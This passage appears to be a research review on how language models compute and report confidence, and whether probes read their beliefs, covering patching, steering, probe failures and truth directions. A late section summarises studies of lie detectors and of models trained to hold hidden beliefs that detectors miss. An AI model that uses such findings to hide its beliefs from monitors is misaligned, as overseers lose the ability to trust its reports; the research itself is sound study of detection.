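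*Activation patching* tests whether one hidden state is enough to restore a behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's embeddings with averages from other questions, which made reported confidence collapse to the lowest class. They then put back the original hidden state at a single position and layer and measured the recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{original} - \text{corrupted}}$$

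Restoring the newline at layer 25 by patching recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. By this measure, a report that fell from 85% to 5% and rose to 25% after patching would have recovered a quarter of its loss.

The hidden state at the newline might encode the answer itself rather than confidence in it. To check, the researchers moved this hidden state from one question to another. A hidden state from a low-confidence answer lowered the reported confidence in a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the reported confidence in a low-confidence one. Swaps between answers with similar confidence caused smaller shifts, so the newline carries information about confidence that is not tied to a particular answer.

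### How much of the report is stored in advance

Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention to trace how information moves between these positions. In a short version of the prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking attention from the final colon to the newline changed up to 21% of the reports. Blocking it from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control. Blocking it from the newline to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. They conclude that the model gathers confidence information from the answer at the newline and later retrieves it at the final colon.

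Information about the answer also reaches the confidence report by routes other than the newline. In the longer prompt with ten classes, cutting off every later position from the answer changed 70% of the reports, and 40% still changed when only the newline kept its access. More than a hundred tokens lie between the newline and the final colon, most of them part of the request, and some of these positions may also evaluate the answer. Blocking only the final colon's access to the answer doesn't rule this out. The experiments are strong evidence that usable confidence information exists before the request, but weaker evidence that it is the main source of the report. Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant pathway rather than the only one.

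The prompt also opens by telling the model that it will see an answer it gave earlier. This could lead the model to evaluate the answer before the word "confidence" appears, so it may not evaluate its answers the same way in ordinary conversation.

The newline played a similar role in Qwen2.5-7B, and in Gemma on mathematics problems and exam questions. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral, patching and swapping at the newline also worked, but replacing the newline's hidden state with an average had no effect. Confidence information builds up over Magistral's written reasoning, so the model can probably retrieve it from there instead.

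### Token probabilities explain little of the report

To test whether the stored signal is a copy of token probability, Kumaran and colleagues calculated six summaries of the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens, including their average, minimum and the first token's value. Together, the six accounted for 10% of the variation in reported confidence, and adding the newline's hidden state accounted for another 38%. (The total is lower than the earlier $R^2$ of 0.75, but the two analyses used different settings to fit their probes.) The researchers interpret this as evidence for a second-order evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

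They also cite the lack of any effect from steering at the colon before the answer. This is weaker evidence, because the answer is already fixed in the prompt and steering there can't change it. The result shows that later positions do not get their confidence information from that colon, but the model could still compute the answer's probability from the answer's own tokens.

The 10% figure is more persuasive but also limited, because none of the six summaries combines different wordings of the same answer. Semantic entropy does, and it might account for more of the variation.

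The model's confidence reports had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly lower than the 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, so a separate evaluation is not necessarily better than the token probabilities.

### Components that inflate confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that make it report high confidence in wrong answers. They used two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then gave a confidence score from 0 to 99. Their measure is the model's preference for high scores over low ones, just before it writes the score:

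$$D = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c \in H} x_c - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c \in L} x_c$$

Here $H$ contains six high scores from 70 to 99, $L$ contains six low scores from 0 to 30, and $x_c$ is the logit of the first token of score $c$.

Zhao and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with the correct one. They kept the cases where this made $D$ fall sharply, meaning that the model had been more confident in its wrong answer than in the right one. They then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the fall by multiplying the change in the first component's output by the sensitivity of $D$ to the second component's input.

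The highest-scoring components were mostly feed-forward networks in the middle and later layers, along with a few attention heads. On two datasets, removing the 3,000 highest-scoring connections (less than 0.6% of the total) eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high scores. In each model, many of the top ten components were the same across datasets.

Steering these ten components away from high confidence greatly reduced overconfidence. On NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.551 to 0.103 and its Brier score from 0.485 to 0.159. But the model answers about one in five of these questions correctly, so always reporting 20% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.16. Most of the improvement therefore comes from reporting lower confidence overall, not from better separating right answers from wrong ones.

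In a further test on Qwen, replacing the model's wrong answer with the right one lowered $D$ by 8.50 on average. A different but plausible wrong answer lowered it by 7.71, and an unrelated phrase by 8.68. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in whatever it said, regardless of whether it is true. Token probability is another possible explanation, because a model's own answer is usually the one to which it assigns the highest probability, so any replacement would be less probable. The components may therefore respond partly to the answer's probability, which would fit a first-order account better than the Gemma results do.

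The researchers also repeated their search with three rewordings of the confidence request, again on Qwen:

| Request for confidence | Average change in $D$ | Top 10 components shared with original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −7.07 | 10 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | −10.63 | 8 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | −3.75 | 7 |
| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | −3.35 | 6 |

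Mostly the same components are involved with each wording, but the size of the effect varies by a factor of three. Even a neutral rewording therefore changes how strongly the confidence report depends on the answer. The test covers one 3-billion-parameter model and one dataset.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

A model's confidence may affect its behaviour even when nobody asks for a report. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied this with 1,000 factual questions, each with four options. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model in up to four phases:

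1. The model had to choose an option. The researchers recorded the token probability of its choice, adjusted for calibration, and asked for its reported confidence in a separate run.
2. The model could abstain by choosing a fifth option. GPT-4o did so on 56.6% of the questions. Its token probability from phase 1 predicted these decisions much better than the difficulty or topic of the question did.
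3. The researchers steered Gemma's hidden states towards high or low confidence. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.
4. The prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold, but GPT-4o was more cautious than instructed. When its adjusted token probability was 80%, it abstained about half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

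The steering result is not conclusive evidence that the steering direction represents confidence. The researchers found the direction by comparing cases where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with cases where the two were closer. Gemma always picks the most probable option, so pushing along this direction should change how often it abstains, even if the direction represents a preference for answering rather than confidence. The link between phases 1 and 2 avoids this problem because the model could not abstain in phase 1, but it is only a correlation.

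In this experiment, a model's reported confidence can't directly cause it to abstain, because the model wrote the report in a separate run and the phase 2 prompt didn't include it. Yet in all four models, reported confidence and token probability each helped predict abstention even when the researchers controlled for the other. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

Probes on Gemma's hidden state at the last position before its answer predicted both adjusted token probability ($R^2$ = 0.58) and reported confidence ($R^2$ = 0.39). Giving a probe one of these measures along with the hidden state hardly improved its prediction of the other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that token probability and reported confidence each reflect part of a richer internal state, and that this state governs whether the model abstains.

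In the trivia experiments, the position before the answer held little information about the confidence report. Multiple-choice prompts may differ because they list the possible answers, so the model can evaluate them before it chooses. At the end of the multiple-choice question, before the options appeared, probes found almost nothing. So where a model computes its confidence seems to depend on when the candidate answers become available.

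Wording had a large effect in phase 4. With the instructions written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. The wording of an instruction can therefore determine whether low confidence leads to abstention. The study did not compare Gemma's hidden states across the paraphrases, so they may have changed the model's confidence or only how it acted on that confidence.

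### Hedging and uncertainty over meanings

Models can also express doubt by hedging. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, studied this in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used another model to score how much doubt each answer expressed. They then found a direction in the hidden states by comparing the average for questions that drew very hedged answers with the average for questions that drew very certain ones. Adding this direction made answers more hedged, and subtracting it made them less hedged. Different sets of questions gave similar directions.

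Ji and colleagues compared hedging with semantic entropy, which is high when sampled answers differ in meaning. The average correlation between them was 0.28 to 0.34 in the three smaller models and 0.60 in Llama 3.1 70B, so hedging may match the variation in a model's answers more closely in larger models.

They also steered answers towards more hedging when semantic entropy was high. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of responses. Correct answers fell slightly, from 48.5% to 46.4%, and refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. Some of the benefit came from disturbing the model in any way, since adding a random direction achieved about a third of the improvement on NQ-Open.

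Ji and colleagues read their direction from the end of the question, before the model has written any answer, whereas Kumaran and colleagues found that steering before the answer did not change confidence reports. The two results are compatible because a hedge is part of the answer, so the model must already have the information it needs to hedge when it starts writing, while a confidence score comes after the answer.

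### Correctness without a useful report

A model's hidden states can also contain information about correctness that its reports leave out. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found a clear case in Gemma 3 4B. On 1,000 trivia questions, the model got 57% right but reported close to full confidence 98% of the time. These are the AUROCs of different ways to tell its right answers from its wrong ones:

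| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Reported confidence | 0.554 |
| Entropy of the first token's probabilities | 0.701 |
| Linear probes, weakest and strongest | 0.619 to 0.837 |

Cacioli calls this a *readout failure*, meaning that the information is present but does not reach the report. But a probe learns from 2,000 answers marked right or wrong, so it might learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, even if the model does not use that information itself.

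Fine-tuning can improve the report. Cacioli trained the model to report confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct. The version planned in advance failed, lowering AUROC to 0.509, because it excluded most of the questions the model got wrong and so left almost no examples of low confidence. A later version included those questions and reached 0.774. Accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points, so the training changed the answers as well as the reports.

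Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared accuracy and reported confidence directly in the hidden states of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, one probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, and another predicted the confidence it would report. The directions the probes used were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.)

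The separation was less clear when Miao and Ungar compared average hidden states instead of probe weights. The similarity reached 0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the same prompt also told it to solve the problem. The relationship between accuracy and reported confidence therefore depends partly on what the model is prompted to do.

### How a cue could change only the report

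Given these results, a cue could change a model's reported confidence without changing the probability of its answer. For example, if praise appears after the answer, in the request for confidence, it can't affect the answer's probability or the hidden state at the newline, because the architecture makes both depend only on earlier text. Any change the praise causes in the report must arise later in the prompt.

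The effect of a cue before the question is harder to interpret, because the cue could change the answer's probability, the evaluation of the answer or only the final choice of a score. To distinguish these, researchers could keep the answer fixed and measure its token probability, the confidence information at the newline and the reported confidence, with and without the cue. If only the reported confidence changed, the cue would have acted after the evaluation. If the information at the newline changed too, the cue would have affected the evaluation.

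None of the six studies tested praise, rudeness or urgency. Kumaran and colleagues say in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that they did not test instructions to respond "confidently" or "uncertainly", and they leave open which stage such wording would affect. Zhao and colleagues used only neutral rewordings.

Miao and Ungar worded their request for a confidence report in eleven ways, ten of which included a note designed to produce a particular level of confidence. For each question, they subtracted the hidden states for low-confidence reports from those for high-confidence reports, then averaged the differences across questions. Adding the resulting direction to Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states raised its average reported confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. Wording can therefore shift hidden states in a direction that changes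 the reported confidence.

Unlike praise, their notes included a request for a level of confidence. The steering also took place in runs where the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, so there was no answer to affect. When the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same run, stronger steering of its confidence made its answers less accurate. A cue that acts on the same direction might therefore change the answer too.

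## What would show that a belief has changed

Any change to a prompt changes the hidden states that come after it, even if it only replaces "please" with "now". A difference between hidden states therefore can't show by itself that a model's belief has changed. To decide which differences count, we need to know what a belief is and how we could measure one in a language model.

### Holding true and guiding action

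Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, distinguish two views of belief. On the *epistemic* view, believing a statement means holding it to be true. On the *functionalist* view, a belief is an internal state that guides behaviour. They adopt the functionalist view, under which a representation can count as a belief even if the model does not hold its content to be true.

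Whether an experiment shows a changed belief can depend on the definition of belief. Suppose a prompt tells the model that the user's word is authoritative, the user says that the capital of France is New York, and the model answers "New York". On the functionalist definition, the representation of New York that guided the answer is a belief, so the model's belief has changed. On the epistemic definition, the model may only be following an instruction while still representing Paris as the capital.

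Under some functionalist definitions, a belief must guide more than a single answer. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true. Someone who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry will take an umbrella, close the windows and cancel a picnic. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), some philosophers also include dispositions to form other mental states, so a belief should lead to further conclusions as well as actions.

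Goldstein and Levinstein also distinguish stored representations, which are in a model's weights, from active ones, which are in its hidden states. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so at most it can change what the model actively represents during one conversation.

### Why outputs may not reveal degrees of belief

Keeling and Street make three claims about *credences*, or degrees of belief. Their semantic claim is that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. These researchers want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, and well-calibrated numbers alone wouldn't show this honesty, because a model could produce them by imitating a well-calibrated person. Their metaphysical claim is that models may plausibly have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. Credences might explain a skill such as spatial reasoning, but so might statistical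 patterns in language. Their epistemic claim is that even if models do have credences, the usual methods may fail to measure them.

A single confidence report is unreliable because sampling might produce 75% on one run and 90% on the next. Researchers can collect many reports, or many answers, and count how often each occurs, but those frequencies depend on the user's sampling settings. In *top-p sampling*, for example, software draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds $p$. With $p$ close to 0, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so it appears certain whatever the question.

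Keeling and Street suggest avoiding this distortion by sampling at the training temperature, usually 1, and setting $p$ to 1 so that every token is eligible. They still see no positive reason to think the resulting frequencies match credences. The later experiments that traced Gemma 3's confidence reports to a stored signal provide part of the missing evidence, but they do not establish that the signal is a degree of belief.

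Token probabilities need a rule that converts them into credences. Keeling and Street consider three such rules and reject them all. Imagine that after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, synonyms such as "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.10, "Probably" 0.12 and irrelevant words 0.08:

| Rule for the credence | Result | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.60 | Leaves out "Sure", which means the same |
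| Probability of "Yes" and its synonyms | 0.70 | The totals for yes and no do not add up to 1 |
| Total for yes, divided by the total for yes and no | 0.875 | Leaves out "Probably", which also expresses a view |

All three rules also give a different result if the question becomes "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" For research on wording, this is the most serious objection to them. If a credence is just the token probability after a particular prompt, almost any rewording changes the model's credence by definition.

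### Why an accurate probe may not read beliefs

Probes don't rely on the model's output, but they have other problems. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on Meta's 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model, closely following a method by Azaria and Mitchell, and then tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the statements were true, so guessing would be right roughly 50% of the time.

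| Test statements | Accuracy, scientific facts | Accuracy, companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after training that included the originals and negations on the other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The ranges cover three layers. A probe that did well on the original statements but worse than chance on negated facts had evidently learned something other than truth.

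They also tested *Contrast-Consistent Search*, a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no true or false labels. It takes a statement and its negation and trains a probe to give them scores $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimise

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term makes the scores add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. A probe can reach a perfect total of 0 without distinguishing true statements from false ones, by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. The probes in two of the three layers did nearly this, despite an adjustment to the hidden states that was meant to prevent it. Accuracy across training runs was between 50% and 57%.

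More varied training sentences could fix the negation problem, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a deeper one would remain. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and many other properties coincide with truth in those statements. A probe trained on them might detect "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks". Adding "According to Wikipedia" could therefore raise the score of a probe that partly detects textbook style, without changing how the model represents the fact.

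Even a probe that always detects truth may not detect the model's beliefs, since the model may not use the information that the probe finds. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who predicts the stock market by reversing the forecasts of an uncle who is always wrong. The resulting predictions are excellent, but the uncle does not believe them or use them when buying stocks.

### Four standards for a belief representation

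In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements. Each is a matter of degree.

*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. A good test would use the locations of well-known cities, not whether humans have free will. Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well.

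*Coherence* means that the readings fit together logically. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading, and a high reading for "Paris is in France" should come with a low reading for "Paris is not in France".

*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading truth from a model's internal representations works across subjects. If true statements about cities lie at one end of a direction and true statements about numbers lie at the opposite end, the model represents truth differently for each subject, and a researcher who reads both the same way will mistake true statements for false ones in one of them.

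*Use* means that the model relies on the representation as it would on a belief. Suppose the model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use.

These standards apply to beliefs at one moment, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how beliefs should develop over a conversation. A natural extension would require a representation to meet the standards both before and after a cue, and the change itself to be coherent. If a prompt moves the model's representation of "London is the capital of France" toward true, its representation of "London is not the capital of France" should move toward false.

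### The reply to the sceptics

Some sceptics argue that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next token. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with how the system reaches it. An investor may care only about making money, but still needs beliefs about companies to do so. Keeping track of what is true could likewise help a model predict text.

Goldstein and Levinstein see a more serious threat in how much a model's behaviour can change after a small change of wording. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied answers. If the second reply is right, changing the wording would alter what the model says but not what it believes.

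The best evidence against the sceptics comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They tested whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to 16 differently worded requests about the same case. Three of the requests asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. The cases were 500 patients who might have kidney disease, 500 players who might be the werewolf in games of Werewolf, and 500 social science experiments with an unknown result.

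For each decision $j$, they assume

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{1 - P(\text{yes}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1 - z}$$

where $z$ is the model's inferred degree of belief. The constant $\alpha_j$ helps set the level of belief at which the model switches from no to yes, and $\beta_j$ sets how sharply it switches. Because $\beta_j$ must be positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

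The answers of the most capable models fitted this simple pattern well. Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from one group of answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. They also stated the same decision in three ways, as a rule to act if the probability is above one third, as a choice in which a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and as a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept the bet than to act under the other wordings. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

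Smolin and Wilder found that a single reported probability captured more than 90% of the predictive power of $z$ in the best models, but Zhang and colleagues found only a weak link between reported confidence and token probability in mostly small models. The two studies compared reports with different quantities, and Smolin and Wilder's strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, is far more capable than those small models.

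They also sampled five pieces of reasoning about each case and asked for a probability several times after each. In two models, differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in these probabilities. Beliefs can therefore differ between conversations with the same model, even when the prompt is the same. To show that a cue changed a belief, researchers need to compare many runs with the cue to many without it.

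Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. The number $z$ could represent whatever consistently drives the answers, including the views of a character the model is playing. Also, $z$ comes from the model's outputs, whereas Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences mean internal states that cause behaviour. The results weaken the objection from instability for capable models, but they don't identify the representation inside the network that a prompt would have to change.

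### Why a moved probe score is not enough

A linear probe computes a score $s = w \cdot h + b$ from a hidden state $h$ and reads a positive score as true. Suppose a new prompt adds the same vector $c$ to the hidden state of every statement. Each score becomes

$$s' = w \cdot (h + c) + b = s + w \cdot c$$

so every score moves by $w \cdot c$. The gap between a true statement and a false one stays the same, because the added term cancels:

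$$s'_{\text{true}} - s'_{\text{false}} = w \cdot (h_{\text{true}} - h_{\text{false}}) = s_{\text{true}} - s_{\text{false}}$$

If two statements start with scores of +2 and −2 and $w \cdot c$ is −3, their scores become −1 and −5. The probe now classifies both statements as false, but their scores still differ by 4. Across many such pairs, accuracy would fall from 100% to 50% while AUROC stayed at 1. Raising the constant $b$ by 3 would restore the original scores.

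Converting the scores to probabilities can hide this. The function $\sigma$ turns scores of +2 and −2 into 88% and 12%, but −1 and −5 into 27% and 0.7%. The difference in probability shrinks from 76 percentage points to 26, although the model separates the statements as well as before. Researchers should therefore compare the scores before converting them.

A common shift also can't be a coherent change of belief about each statement, because it would move both "London is the capital of France" and "London is not the capital of France" toward false. It could still affect behaviour, for example by making the model more likely to say "no" to everything, but that would be a change in the model's tendency to agree.

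Real prompts move different hidden states by different amounts, so researchers need control statements on unrelated subjects. Suppose a prompt claims that London is the capital of France, and the score for that statement rises from −2 to +1. If the scores for false statements about Japan rise by 2.5 on average, only 0.5 of the 3-point increase is specific to the claim.

### What each possible finding would support

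Suppose a cue such as a user's false claim changes the model's answer from "Paris" to "London", and researchers compare probe scores with and without the cue. They could find any of the following:

| Finding | What it would support | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the output moves | The model changed its answer but not its belief | The probe reads something the model does not use |
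| All scores shift together | The cue changed a general feature, such as tone or readiness to agree | The probe partly detects style |
| The truth direction rotates, but a new probe can still decode truth | The model keeps the distinction in a different form | The information is present but unused |
| The scores for Paris and London exchange places | The model now represents the false claim as true | Role-play, or a representation of what the user believes |
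| The change spreads to related questions and drives later behaviour | The model has a changed belief, at least within the conversation | Consistent role-play, or accepting a premise because the user wants it |

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and a rotation moves a true statement from (2, 0) to (0, 2) and a false one from (−2, 0) to (0, −2). A probe that reads the first number now gives both statements a score of 0. A new probe that reads the second number separates them perfectly, so the old probe's failure does not show that the model has lost the knowledge.

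Retraining the probe can hide the fact that true and false statements have swapped places. If the true statement moves to (−2, 0) and the false one to (2, 0), a new probe trained on the correct labels learns to read the first number in reverse and is again perfectly accurate. Researchers should therefore keep the original probe and also check statements that the prompt does not dispute. If those stay in place while Paris and London swap, the change is specific to the claim. If all true and false statements swap, the model may only have reversed how it encodes truth. Steering can help test for this, because if a push towards the former "true" end now makes the model deny statements, the encoding has probably reversed.

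Role-play is harder to rule out. A model playing a character who thinks London is the capital of France might also write that the French parliament meets there and plan a diplomat's journey to London. Researchers can test for this by giving the model a task outside the story, such as addressing a real letter to the French government. If it writes "Paris", role-play explains the earlier answers better than a changed belief does. To test whether the model was only agreeing with the user, researchers could state that the user needs the correct answer and will lose money if given a wrong one.

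Such tests also change the prompt. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model can base its response on anything in its context, so no wording can reveal what the model "really" thinks independently of that context. If the answer returns to "Paris" after a warning about money, the model may have kept its belief throughout, or the warning may have changed it back. Probe scores recorded before the warning can help distinguish these possibilities if the probe meets the four standards.

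*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) addresses role-play by defining a *default belief*, a position that the model's ordinary assistant persona consistently states when it has no incentive to lie. The test asks each question five times with a standard assistant prompt and keeps only questions that the assistant answers correctly. If the model contradicts its default belief while playing a character, the answer counts as a lie. This gives researchers a fixed point of comparison, but it can't distinguish a lie from a real change in belief. If a prompt contained good evidence against the default belief and the model accepted that evidence, its new answer would still count as a lie.

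Another approach is to train models to hold a hidden belief and then see whether detectors find it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) created 13 such models and checked that their hidden beliefs appeared in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. When a prompt told the model to lie, detectors based on hidden states or token probabilities had worked better in more capable models, but they did much worse on the trained models. A judge that read the models' reasoning was still fairly accurate (82%), partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there. A probe that works on prompted lies can therefore miss a belief acquired in training, so unchanged probe scores are only weak evidence that a belief has stayed the same.

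## How instructions, context and role-play change the encoding of truth

A prompt can shift a statement's hidden state along a truth direction, or change the direction itself, without adding any information about the statement. Researchers have tested prompts ranging from a few extra words to long conversations in which the model plays a role.

### A question before the statement and "Answer:" after it

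In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) compared two prompts. One contains only a statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", and the other puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. They trained a separate linear probe for each prompt at every layer, using the hidden state of the prompt's last token. They tested four instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B.

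The statements come from nine tasks. Three require only remembered facts: statements of where a city is, negated versions ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") and combinations of two such facts. Three more require the model to count how many cities on a list are in a given country. The last three contain equations with one, two or three operations.

Two tests compare the probes. The *cosine test* measures whether their weight vectors point the same way:

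$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\|w_1\|\,\|w_2\|}$$

The *transfer test* takes a probe trained on hidden states from one prompt, applies it to hidden states from the other, and measures its AUROC. If AUROC falls, the probe is ranking false statements above true ones more often. Shifting all its scores by the same amount would not change AUROC.

The directions from the two prompts were nearly perpendicular for the three tasks that required recalling facts. They were almost as different as two random directions, which usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional hidden states. For counting and arithmetic, the directions were more alike in the last layers.

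Poulis and colleagues also tried other requests, such as "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?" The requests all gave similar directions despite their different wording, but these prompts all ended with "Answer:", which could account for some of the similarity.

### Separating the question from the ending

The bare statement ends with a full stop and the longer prompt with a colon, so the two probes read different tokens. Control prompts separate this difference from the effect of the question:

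| Text before the statement | Text after it | Direction compared with the bare statement's |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Nearly perpendicular for simple facts |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer." | Almost the same result as with the colon |
| "Is the following correct?" | Nothing | Closely aligned |
| "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Low similarity in most layers, but higher than with a request to judge truth |

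The punctuation mark hardly matters, but the word "Answer" does. With the question alone, the truth direction stays close to the original one.

The third row also applies to the full prompt, because text added after the statement can't change the hidden state at the statement's full stop. At that position, the truth direction is the same with or without "Answer:", and it is close to the direction for the bare statement. The nearly perpendicular direction appears at a later token, just before the model replies. This suggests that the model still encodes the statement's truth in much the same way where the statement ends, then encodes its verdict differently where it must answer.

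The request to judge truth has some effect of its own, since unrelated sentences before the statement changed the truth direction less. The request also made the encoding of truth more similar across tasks. At layer 25, probes trained on equations with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts without the request, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. The unrelated sentences did not produce this improvement. In the Gemma models, the improvement was clearer for probes trained on counting than for those trained on arithmetic.

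### Perpendicular directions can both work

A probe trained with one prompt can still work with another, even when the cosine between the two prompts' probe directions is near zero. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, with true statements at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1). A probe with direction (1, 0) uses only the first number, and one with direction (0, 1) uses only the second. Their cosine is 0, but both separate the statements perfectly.

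Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore use a version of the cosine that takes account of how the hidden states vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which describes how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. In the example, the two numbers always rise and fall together, so this measure is 1. Across pairs of datasets in Llama 3.3 70B, it accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

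The transfer test is therefore better evidence of a practical change, and its results are more mixed. When Poulis and colleagues applied probes trained on bare statements to the longer prompt, AUROC for city statements and their negations fell sharply at some layers but not at others. AUROC fell consistently for the counting tasks and less for arithmetic.

A probe's results can depend on the layer even when the prompt stays the same. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain statements about cities got negated statements almost perfectly backwards, ranking false statements above true ones, but in the middle layers they ranked them correctly. Early-layer probes probably measure a mixture of truth and sentence form, so a result from a single early layer may have little to do with truth.

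### A premise before the statement

Adding a relevant fact to the prompt is a larger change, and it should affect how likely a statement is to be true. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether probe scores respond correctly to such facts. They used the 7B and 13B Llama 2 models and the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B.

In one dataset, the prompt asks a school science question, such as when New York has its shortest period of daylight. It then labels some premises as correct, for example that December is in New York's winter, and ends with a proposed answer. In the other dataset, the premise describes a picture that the model can't see ("Four children are playing in some water") and the second sentence makes a further claim about it ("The children are wet"). The *premise effect* is the change in the probe's probability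 for the last sentence:

$$PE = p(h \mid q) - p(h)$$

where $h$ is the last sentence and $q$ is the premise. It should be positive if the premise supports the sentence and negative if it contradicts it.

Schouten and colleagues also labelled the premises as incorrect. These are the average probabilities from the most accurate logistic-regression probes for Llama 2 7B, which saw no premises in training:

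| Premise | Science, supported | Science, contradicted | Picture, supported | Picture, contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "correct" | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Labelled "incorrect" | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

Without a premise, the overall average was 0.50 on both datasets. Calling the premises incorrect moved the scores most of the way back to that level for the science questions, but had almost no effect for the pictures. An incorrect description of children playing in water gives no reason to think the children are wet, yet the probe still gave such claims a high probability. A known flaw in the picture data may explain part of this. The wording of the second sentence often reveals the right label, so supported claims may score high even without a premise.

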